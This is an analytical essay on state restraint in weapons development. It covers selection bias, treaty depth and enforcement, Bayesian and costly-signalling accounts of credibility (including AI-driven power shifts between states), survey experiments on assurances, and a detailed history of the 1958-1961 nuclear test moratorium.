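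Critics accused the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke of this error. George and Smoke replied that they had not tried to measure how often deterrence succeeds. Collier and Mahoney explain that the pair wanted to understand the different ways deterrence fails, so failures were the proper cases to study. Maas and AI Impacts can make the same defence, and their selection becomes a problem mainly when other writers treat the results as a success rate.

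Nobody can count decisions that left no record, so Maas can say that the known total is probably too low but not by how much. Some forgotten weapons really were unworkable, so dropping them was not restraint.

The record also looks better than it is because a state that secretly breaks an agreement appears to be keeping it until someone finds out. For years, the Soviet Union appeared to have given up biological weapons while it secretly kept developing them.

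An older example is the naval agreement that the great powers reached in Washington in the early 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe how several members exceeded the limits. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000. Robert Kaufman, whose history of the treaty they cite, found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and that the United States failed to detect most of its violations, so an American judging the treaty at the time would have been too optimistic about Japan's compliance.

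The verdict on a case can therefore depend on when it is judged. Geddes found a similar problem in Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile. Hirschman suggested that competing groups might learn in time that they gained nothing by pushing up prices and wages. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then risen to 10%. When Geddes extended the figures to 1972, she saw no sign that the lesson had lasted. Collier and Mahoney replied that Hirschman had allowed for the opposite reading, and that stopping at an unlucky date causes error but not a consistent bias. Secret violations do push the error in one direction, because almost every violation discovered later turns an apparent success into a failure.

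Maas's claim and the warning about secret violations can both be true. The claim is about how often people who could build something decide not to, and the warning is about how often a rival that seems to be holding back really is.

In the invented example, restraint could be more common than historians think and also be matched less often by rivals. Suppose that besides the 40 announced episodes, governments secretly dropped 20 other weapons. They then held back 60 times, 50% more than the record shows. But these 20 decisions are no evidence of how rivals respond to restraint, because a rival that never learned of a decision could not respond to it. Now suppose that in 3 of the 12 matched episodes the other side was secretly cheating. The true rate of matching falls from 30% to 9 out of 40, or about 23%.

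The two kinds of missing evidence can overlap. A rival might secretly stop its own programme in response to another state's restraint, and historians would wrongly record that it had not responded. If this happened in 3 of the 28 unmatched episodes, the matching rate would return to 30%. Secret stopping is probably less common than secret cheating, since a government that stops usually wants credit, but one that fears its neighbours may want them to believe it still has the weapon.

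### Treaties that ask for little

Even accurate evidence that states kept an agreement can mislead, because states choose which agreements to join. King and colleagues describe a similar problem in elections. New York's small Liberal Party often endorsed no one in districts where it expected to lose, so a researcher who studied every Liberal endorsement would still overestimate the party's support.

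In the 1990s, a group of scholars of international law and politics reported that states generally keep their regulatory treaties despite little enforcement. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or sudden economic change, and that help and discussion work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it meant.

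They compared the scholars to a member of a school board who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, and a rival district has not. She attends fifteen concerts in each district and counts few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

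In the same way, governments may avoid treaties that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to know each treaty's depth of cooperation, which they defined as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A government can comply perfectly with a shallow treaty while changing almost nothing.

A model of two trading countries shows why depth and enforcement should go together. Both countries start with tariffs of 100% and would both gain from cutting them together. At first, each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. As the agreed cut gets larger, the benefit of the treaty rises, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country raises its tariffs again for a number of periods.

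In the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a penalty lasting two periods. Even if the penalty lasts forever, the largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%. These figures depend on the three scholars' assumptions, but the general pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Countries that are unwilling to punish each other can sustain only small cuts, so they will sign modest treaties and keep them.

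Several famous treaties fit this account. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building, and allowed more missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in the ozone-depleting gases covered by the Montreal Protocol came before governments had ratified it.

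Trade provides better evidence because its rules became stricter over time. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much easier to punish violations. Under the old system, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The new World Trade Organization authorised retaliation automatically unless every member objected or the offender corrected the violation.

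Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War do not fit Downs and colleagues' argument so well. They removed a whole class of missiles from Europe, cut conventional forces there and reduced strategic nuclear arsenals, all without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it shows how much their argument depends on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. They admit that their measure is crude. It uses conditions when states signed, or the trend up to then, as a substitute for the world without a treaty.

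Later scholars tried to separate the two effects with statistics. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons had found that these governments restricted payments less often. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that governments mostly accepted Article VIII when they were already able to comply. After she allowed for this, little of the effect remained.

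Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can attract states inclined to comply and still hold them to their promise later. They compared states that had accepted the duty with similar states that had not, and still found an effect. Their method can match states only on things researchers can measure, such as economic conditions, and not on private plans, which matter most when the subject is a secret weapons programme.

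Historians should label an episode as matched restraint only if the rival had intended to build the weapon. Suppose the rival had no such plans in 8 of the 12 episodes labeled as matched in the example. Restraint by one side then changed the other side's conduct in only 4 of the 40 episodes, or 10%, even though 30% looked like successes.

A state that announces restraint may also be giving up very little. If American leaders agreed with Joy that their country was safer without biological weapons, the fact that they kept their decision is weak evidence about whether a government would keep a promise it badly wanted to break. To learn that, a historian needs evidence of what the government was planning before the promise, such as budgets, equipment orders or test schedules.

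## When restraint is read as sincere

A historian can sometimes check a government's promise of restraint against its old budgets and equipment orders, but a rival government has to judge the promise at the time, usually without seeing those papers. An actor is sincere if it intends to keep holding back, which no outsider can observe directly. The rival has to infer that intention from what the actor does, what the rival already believed, and what an insincere actor would probably have done in the same position.

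### How far one act should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines these three things. Suppose a rival starts with the belief, called its prior, that there is a 30% chance a government is sincere about giving up a weapon. The government then closes a weapons plant. The rival thinks 60% of sincere governments would do this, but so would 20% of insincere ones, which might want to look peaceful or save money.

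Imagine 100 such governments. Thirty are sincere, and 18 of them close the plant. Seventy are insincere, and 14 of them close it. Of the 32 governments that close a plant, 18 are sincere, so the rival's belief should rise from 0.30 to 0.56. In general, if *p* is the prior belief, *s* the share of sincere actors who would take the step and *i* the share of insincere actors who would also take it:

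belief after the act = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*i*)

| Prior belief | Sincere actors who would do it | Insincere actors who would do it | Belief after the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 20% | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 50% | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 20% | 0.14 |

An observer's belief that a government is sincere hardly changes if half of all insincere governments would also have closed the plant. If a rival starts with a belief of only 0.05, the same closure that persuaded a less suspicious observer raises it only to 0.14. A rival may therefore doubt a government's sincerity either because the act was easy to copy or because the rival already distrusted the government. An act that required a greater sacrifice would solve the first problem, but it may not be enough to solve the second.

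Several acts of restraint can convince a rival even when a single act would not. If sincere governments are three times as likely as insincere ones to perform an act of restraint, each such act triples the odds the rival gives to sincerity. A rival that starts with a 0.30 probability that the government is sincere reaches 0.79 after two acts and 0.92 after three, while one that starts at 0.05 reaches 0.81 after four. In Grace's model of an AI race, a player should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that the other player will too, so the first rival needs to see three acts and the second needs four.

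In a strategy of graduated initiatives, one side makes a series of small concessions and invites a reply. The strategy depends on evidence of sincerity accumulating across the concessions, so each must provide separate evidence. For example, closing three plants under a single order is less than three times as informative as closing one.

These percentages are invented, and governments don't calculate them. But Eisenhower's doubts about the Soviet test halt of 1958 amounted to a claim that an insincere government would have been almost as likely to stop testing then as a sincere one.

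### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classified the costs that can make a signal convincing by whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether the total depends on what the sender does next. Quek added two kinds to the two that international relations scholars had mostly worked with, sunk costs and tying hands, which the political scientist James Fearon described in 1997.

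| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | Example for a threat | Example for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Paying to dismantle a plant |
| Installment | Later | No | Running that base year after year | Paying each year to host foreign inspectors |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of it by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Leaving a deposit abroad that the sender gets back if it holds back |
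| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Making a threat in public | Making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |

Real acts usually combine several kinds of costly signal. A foreign nuclear base costs money to build and then to maintain (about $260 million a year for a NATO base, Quek estimated), and it carries a continuing risk of accidents. Dismantling a plant wastes money and leaves the government less able to produce the weapon, and that lost capacity may matter more to a rival than the money.

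Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. All of them read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
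| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was no more convincing than none, except when the sender could recover it. Quek suggested that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a stronger one. Even at the highest level, installment costs were not significantly more convincing than a free threat.

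Comparisons within a row are the safest. When X incurred no cost, people who read about tying hands still rated the threat a full point higher than those who read about sunk costs, so the wording alone must have affected the answers. The experiment also concerned threats, where X had to show that it would act. The results don't guarantee that the same costs work equally well for a government announcing restraint, which has to show that it won't act.

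### When an aggressive actor gains by waiting

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor way to reassure others when the sender expects to become much stronger. In their model, AI will give one state overwhelming power, and a rival must decide whether to attack before that happens. The state may be aggressive, or it may be restrained and have no wish to use that power against the rival. Both types want to avoid an attack in the meantime.

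Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would lose 10 units in a war now, and that an aggressive state would gain 50 by waiting and then using its power. A restrained state would spend up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 60, because preventing the war would also keep its chance of gaining 50. The aggressive state would spend any amount the restrained one would, so the spending doesn't help the rival tell them apart. The same is true of installment costs, which the sender must bear whatever it does later.

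Tying hands works differently. If the state would lose 60 by breaking its word, even an aggressive one would do better to keep it. The rival still could not tell which kind of state it faced, but it would not need to. A reducible cost can work the same way if the deposit is large enough. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. They admit that a powerful enough state might take the chips back.

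The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a partial precedent for an automatic penalty. Under the United Nations resolution that accompanied it, any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Such a penalty cannot deter a state that has become strong enough to ignore it.

Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A signal has to convince others of how the sender will behave when it has far more power than it has today. Good conduct under present constraints may be weak evidence of conduct without them, and a sum of money that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

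The type-shift problem is that the sender's intentions may change. A sincere president may lose the next election, or may come to want different things as power gets closer. In the model, the rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss if the sender turned on it. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from later domination, it attacks when that chance is above 10%, even if it is certain that the present government is sincere.

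Nineteenth-century Germany shows how a change of leaders can undo reassurance. After defeating Austria, Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory, and he later built a network of treaties to convince other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. According to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, this reassurance helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades, until his successors undermined it. A French or Russian official who had judged Bismarck's intentions correctly could still have been wrong about Germany's intentions under his successors.

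Patell and Guest's pessimism is justified in ordinary cases of restraint when a state can hold back and still grow stronger. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between states, argued in 2000 that a trustworthy state can prove itself with a gesture risky enough that an untrustworthy one would not make it. His argument works best when the state gives up something an aggressor would need. A government that destroys its weapons and disbands the teams that made them becomes less able to attack, so an aggressive government would lose more by copying it. A government that pauses research for six months but keeps its staff and equipment gives up much less.

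Even a costly measure can have a second, unwanted meaning. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close. They think regular diplomacy helps more with changing intentions because officials can renew their assurances as circumstances change, although the assurances themselves are cheap talk.

### Why observers misread each other

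Bayes' rule describes how an observer should treat evidence, while Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) examines how leaders actually treat it. Jervis argued that leaders tend to fit new information to their existing beliefs, and that a government that knows its own aims are peaceful often assumes others know it too. It may therefore underestimate how much proof a rival needs.

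Ole Holsti described an extreme case of distrusting restraint in a 1962 study of public statements about the Soviet Union by John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. When Dulles thought that Soviet behaviour was becoming less hostile, he attributed the change to weakness or necessity, and his low opinion of the Soviet leadership hardly changed. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles suggested that the men might go on to make weapons, and that he would rather see them on guard duty. Holsti called this way of thinking an "inherent bad faith" model.

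An observer with this model thinks an insincere government would be as likely as a sincere one to take any friendly step, so by Bayes' rule no number of such steps changes the observer's belief that the government is sincere. An observer who only has a low prior, such as 0.05, can still change its mind after several convincing acts.

Assuming bad faith is not always a mistake. In Patell and Guest's example, the rival is right to learn nothing from a sunk cost, because an aggressive state would incur it too. A fair test of the assumption is whether the observer can say in advance what act would change its mind. Dulles, by contrast, had an unflattering explanation for both a large Soviet army and a smaller one.

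*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) draws on research by Jonathan Mercer and others which suggests that people attribute a rival's bad behaviour to its character and an ally's to its circumstances. Dulles attributed a rival's good behaviour to circumstances. A rival's announcement of restraint is therefore harder to believe, because observers explain away the good act and remember the bad ones.

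Observers also pay attention to different things. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares British judgments of Nazi Germany with American judgments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Political leaders often relied on vivid information, such as personal impressions of foreign leaders, and sometimes overlooked costly acts. Intelligence organisations concentrated on the adversary's military inventory. A halt to testing may do little to convince either group, since the existing warheads remain in the inventory and the absence of a test is not very vivid.

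Inexpensive acts can matter more than the theory suggests. Jervis noticed that many of Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 cost little and did little to improve the American military position, so one might expect the Soviet Union to discount them. Quek argues that such moves can still matter because some contain reducible costs. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and this was one of the main pieces of intelligence Khrushchev received just before he wrote to propose a settlement. Preparing hospitals costs little compared with a naval blockade, but a government that expects no fighting has little reason to do it.

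A government that wants to show restraint can point to ordinary arrangements that would make no sense if it planned to resume the program. For example, reassigning a laboratory's staff to other work may be more convincing than a speech about peace.

### What surveys found about assurances

An assurance is a promise not to harm the other side, often on condition that it does something in return. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) uses a mathematical model to compare assurances with threats, and finds that threats are useful in many disputes, while assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. Cebul and his co-authors argue that scholars have neglected assurances, and that this helps explain why a country as powerful as the United States often fails to get its way by threatening others.

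A state's strength makes its threats more believable and its promises less so, because a strong state can easily come back with another demand. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma, and reports that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. In one of his cases, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq could meet 70% of their demands and still have no guarantee against another attack.

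In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,028 Americans. The participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to a group of islands that Japan administers. China threatened to put pressure on American forces if Washington refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. The researchers varied two details at random:

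- whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region;
- whether China had respected an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands for five years, or had pressed Vietnam for more.

Participants then judged on a five-point scale whether China would challenge American forces even after getting the islands. Those who read that China had respected its deal trusted the assurance about a third of a point more. Making China the stronger power reduced trust by about a fifth of a point and made the threat more believable by 0.4 points. China's record with Vietnam had no measurable effect on whether participants believed its threat, so in this scenario a reputation for restraint did not look like weakness. That reputation also made participants about 13% less willing to resist the demand.

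These effects are real, but China's record with Vietnam accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much people trusted the assurance. The study also had no group that heard nothing about Vietnam, so it cannot separate the trust China gained by respecting the deal from the trust it lost by breaking it. A government that wants to know whether restraint will improve its reputation needs a measure of the trust gained.

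Takei looked at broken promises more closely. In May 2024 he asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments.

The reminder reduced trust in China by 0.40 points. Trust in Japan, an American ally, fell from 3.07 to 2.91. The share who thought they would probably believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, and the drop for Japan was not statistically significant.

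Because the buildup was the same in both versions, Takei could isolate the effect of the broken commitment. In the earlier experiment, the version of China that broke its deal had also behaved more aggressively. An effect was also less likely in Takei's scenario, since Americans were outside observers and the commitment was vague. But the results were weaker on four other measures, including trust in the country's government and willingness to work with it. Only three of eight comparisons showed a significant drop, and breaking the commitment did not hurt China more than Japan on any of the four measures.

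Takei's experiment shows that breaking a promise reduces trust. He leaves open whether the risk of losing trust makes a promise more believable, which is what tying hands requires. All three surveys also used ordinary Americans and invented crises. Cebul and his colleagues found similar results among the participants who most resembled policymakers, but the studies cannot show how a Soviet or Chinese official would have reacted to a real pause.

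### Six things to record about a case

A historian who asks whether a rival had good reason to believe in a restraint episode needs evidence on six points:

- Cost to the actor. What did the actor give up, compared with what it had planned to do?
- Ease of copying. Would an insincere government in the same position have done the same? If it could expect to be stronger after waiting, even a large payment is weak evidence.
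- Visibility. What could the rival see for itself? Patell and Guest point out that two things need checking: that the known facilities comply, and that no unknown ones exist. The second is usually much harder.
- Reversibility. How long would it take to resume, and how much would it cost? A government can restart tests more easily than it can rebuild a stockpile and rehire the people who made it.
- The rival's prior belief. What did the rival think of the actor before the episode began? The evidence must be older than the announcement, because otherwise a historian might infer deep distrust from the rival's disbelief and then use that distrust to explain the disbelief. It also helps to know whether the rival had said what would change its mind.
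- Conflicting evidence from the same government. Did other acts point the other way? In Bayes' terms, if a contrary act is three times as likely to come from an insincere government, it cancels one plant closure and brings belief back from 0.56 to 0.30.

Conflicting evidence can come from another agency, as when American intelligence spread false stories about germ weapons that the president had renounced. It can also come from the battlefield. In October 1950 American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The historian Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and his co-authors cite, argued that the crossing convinced Mao Zedong that America had aggressive intentions, and that he dismissed its later promises of restraint.

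The rival also decides which actors it treats as part of a government. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, an AI system that could beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Its developer, DeepMind, was a London company owned by an American one. A rival that thinks this way may see a private laboratory's new model as evidence against a government's promise to slow down, or a government contract as evidence against a laboratory's promise.

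## Restraint that was reversed: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out no announced nuclear tests. Each government had declared a halt on its own terms, without a treaty requiring it, and the terms changed several times. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States began testing underground two weeks later.

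The Soviet Union resumed testing twice, in 1958 and in 1961, and broke a promise only the second time. The governments' own statements therefore only partly support the usual account in histories of a joint moratorium that the Soviet Union broke.

### The Soviet halt of March 1958

When the Soviet Union stopped testing on 31 March 1958, its legislature, the Supreme Soviet, decreed that the government would be free to test again if other nuclear powers kept testing. Khrushchev (1958), in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, privately gave the Chinese premier the same condition. He argued that fallout was harming people's health, and that a ban would be easier to agree while only three countries had the bomb. Eisenhower had complained that the condition was in "small type", but Khrushchev did not hide it.

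Western observers doubted his motives. *Nuclear Tests* (1958), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, attributed the decision mainly to its "political and propaganda value". Eisenhower had once thought about a moratorium in much the same way, telling his National Security Council in May 1954 that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot" and improve America's image, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). He could therefore easily suspect the Soviets of wanting a halt for publicity.

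The United States went ahead with the tests it had already planned. That September the Soviet Union's acting representative at the United Nations circulated a statement in which Khrushchev counted more than thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July (Arkadev, 1958, *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*). Khrushchev accused the Western governments of using the Soviet halt to gain a military advantage. Of the report's labels, "ignored" fits the halt better than "exploited", because Washington had announced its series before Moscow stopped and there is no sign that it added tests in response.

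### How three separate halts came to overlap

During the summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether violations of a test ban could be detected. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

Eisenhower responded the next day in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (Eisenhower, 1958). He offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. He also offered to renew the halt each year as part of a treaty, provided that inspections were working and the powers were making progress on wider disarmament.

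Khrushchev dismissed a one-year halt as meaningless, because a year was exactly the time needed to prepare the next series of tests. He called the conditions loopholes and suggested that the West wanted to lull the public. He also announced that continued Western testing had released the Soviet Union from its March promise. He still agreed to talks and proposed that they last two or three weeks, but they lasted more than three years.

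All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October. The Americans and the British stopped on 31 October, when the talks opened, but the Soviet Union went on testing at a second site. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, issued on 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) said that these tests relieved the United States of any obligation to suspend its own, but that it would not resume testing "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped as well.

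When all three countries finally stopped testing, neither superpower considered itself bound by the moratorium. The Soviet Union had invoked an exit condition it had announced in advance, and the United States had chosen not to invoke its own.

### What each side promised, and what it did not

In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halts by two months, to 31 December. The Soviet Union replied with a new promise not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) quoted the Soviet news agency Tass, which said the Soviet government would be free of this pledge "only in the case of resumption" by the West. Time magazine noted that this left the Americans to choose between the propaganda loss of testing first and letting the halt continue.

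Eisenhower made no matching promise. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he announced on 29 December that the American halt would expire in two days. The United States would then be free to test but would give notice first. In the meantime, it would continue weapons research in its laboratories.

| Date | Promise | Stated way out | What happened |
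|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | The Soviet Union stops testing | Other nuclear powers go on testing | They did, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn |
| 22 August 1958 | The United States stops for a year from the start of talks | The Soviet Union resumes | It tested in November, but the United States held back anyway |
| 28 August 1959 | The Soviet Union will not resume | The Western powers resume | The United States and Britain did not; France began testing in 1960 |
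| 29 December 1959 | The United States will give notice before testing | None needed, since it declared itself free | It announced new tests on 5 September 1961, after three Soviet ones |

As ordinarily understood, the Soviet promise of 1959 was still in force in August 1961. Eisenhower's declaration that he was free to test did not cancel it, because only an actual test would have ended it. The Soviet Union therefore broke its promise when it resumed testing, although the promise was a unilateral pledge and not an agreement. The United States would have broken no promise if it had resumed first after giving notice.

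The best defence of Moscow is that France, a member of NATO, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested four by the end of April 1961. The Soviet pledge referred to "the Western Powers" without listing them. But France had never tested before, so it had nothing to resume, and the same Soviet statement offered a treaty only to the American and British governments. The Soviet Union also waited a year and a half after the first French test before testing again.

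People later treated several assumptions as part of the moratorium. No government had promised to stop preparing for tests, and only the United States had promised to give notice before resuming them. The governments had not agreed on inspections, so each side had to assume that the other was not testing in secret.

### The decision to resume

The halt came close to becoming a treaty. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban on everything except small underground tests, with a further moratorium on those. The heads of government still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the extra moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal at the Paris summit that month disappeared.

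When Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department wanted to resume testing. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an expert panel under the physicist James Fisk also recommended testing if the Geneva talks made no timely progress. Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had misgivings, and American officials worried that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret.

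Khrushchev was under similar pressure. On 26 July he told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that Soviet scientists had proposed a bomb of 100 megatons (100 million tons of TNT) and wanted tests for it. He said he had told them that the Americans might begin testing "and thereby help us", according to the Soviet minutes, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He also recalled telling Kennedy in Vienna that if the United States began tests, the Soviet Union would follow.

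McCloy could reasonably have concluded that the Soviet Union would not resume testing first. Yet that same month Khrushchev told a special meeting at the Kremlin that he had decided to end the moratorium. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the only person there who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security.

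Tass announced the decision on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. The Americans already knew through intelligence channels, and the White House responded about two hours later, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. The first Soviet test followed on 1 September. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, answered by reading out the 30 August statement again.

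Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, left the offer open until 9 September but ordered American tests to resume underground and in the laboratory, where they would cause no fallout. Khrushchev rejected the offer on its last day.

### Preparing to test while negotiating

After the first explosion, the British Foreign Office told reporters that such tests take a long time to arrange, so the Russians must have been preparing them "while still talking at Geneva", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate dated 7 September, put the decision to resume testing in late July and reported that preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months. If Khrushchev was right in 1958 that a series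 takes a year to prepare, work on this one would have started in 1960.

But the same estimate described those preparations as contingent, meaning the Soviet Union could have used or abandoned them. The CIA thought Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to test first and take the blame. Khrushchev's remark to McCloy, which the Soviet minutes record independently, fits that reading well. If Soviet leaders did expect the United States to resume testing, they would have prepared their sites even if they meant to keep their promise.

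The Americans were preparing too, though less thoroughly. According to the Office of the Historian's document list *August 1961*, Kennedy approved larger laboratory experiments on 7 August, more than three weeks before the Soviet announcement, and the next day his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby test plan. The timing suggests that both governments doubted the halt would last.

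Preparation alone therefore does not show that the Soviet Union negotiated in bad faith from the start. What Khrushchev told foreign officials is stronger evidence of deception. In July he gave McCloy the impression that he would not be the first to resume testing. In September he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the Soviet Union planned to test bombs of 10 to 20 megatons to prove the trigger for a larger weapon, which it would not explode. In late October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded.

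American officials cited the Soviet Union's secret test preparations as a reason not to trust any informal halt. In November 1961 Rusk refused to promise that the United States would not test before there was a treaty. On 2 March 1962 Kennedy announced preparations for tests in the atmosphere. He said the Soviet Union had prepared in secret while it negotiated, and he ruled out another moratorium without inspections. The breach made a second informal halt much harder to arrange, even if the Soviet government wanted one.

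### Why the Soviet Union went first

Soviet leaders publicly attributed their return to nuclear testing to the dispute over Berlin. Khrushchev wanted the Western powers to accept a German peace treaty that would end their occupation rights in West Berlin, and in August 1961 East Germany closed the border inside the city. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) tied the announcement of renewed testing to his fear that the closure had made Western concessions less likely. According to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, from the news digest Real Time 1960s, he insisted on 9 September that the Soviet Union had resumed testing only because the West was threatening war over Germany.

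The Berlin crisis explains the timing of the Soviet tests better than it explains the wish to test. Preparations began well before the summer's crisis over the border, and Soviet weapon designers had their own reasons for testing. The CIA listed antimissile defences, warheads with very high and very low yields, and better use of scarce nuclear material. It concluded that technical pressure to test had been building for some time and that Berlin provided the political reason to resume.

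Tsarapkin later gave a third Soviet reason in Geneva, arguing that the United States was ahead in weapons and that the Soviet Union could not let it keep that lead. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered a "relatively weak position". Neither statement proves why Khrushchev acted in July 1961, but a government that believes it is behind has more to gain from testing than one that is ahead.

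The French tests probably mattered least. The CIA did not list them among the Soviet motives, and Khrushchev claimed he resumed testing "only" because of Western threats over Germany. The French tests could have made the decision easier to defend even if they did not cause it.

The announcement also came just before a conference of non-aligned leaders in Belgrade. The CIA thought Moscow preferred to act before the conference could condemn new tests by either side, and expected frightened neutral governments to then press the United States to negotiate. The conference sent Nehru and Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, to Moscow with an appeal for talks. When they met, Khrushchev conceded that the tests had made Kennedy's position more difficult, because a president who favoured peace would now look intimidated, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the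 Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961).

### How much the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union resumed testing first, so it could test in the atmosphere for nearly eight months before the United States did. The American series in the Pacific ran from 25 April to 3 November 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 together, compared with 231 atmospheric tests by both countries and Britain from 1953 to 1958.

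A head start in testing does not necessarily bring a military advantage. In September 1961 the CIA thought it very unlikely that the Soviet tests could produce usable new weapons within a few months. After the Soviet autumn series, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still believed that the United States would be safe without atmospheric tests, although Rusk and the Joint Chiefs disagreed. The 50-megaton explosion frightened people, but Khrushchev described even the 100-megaton weapon to McCloy mainly as cheap for its power.

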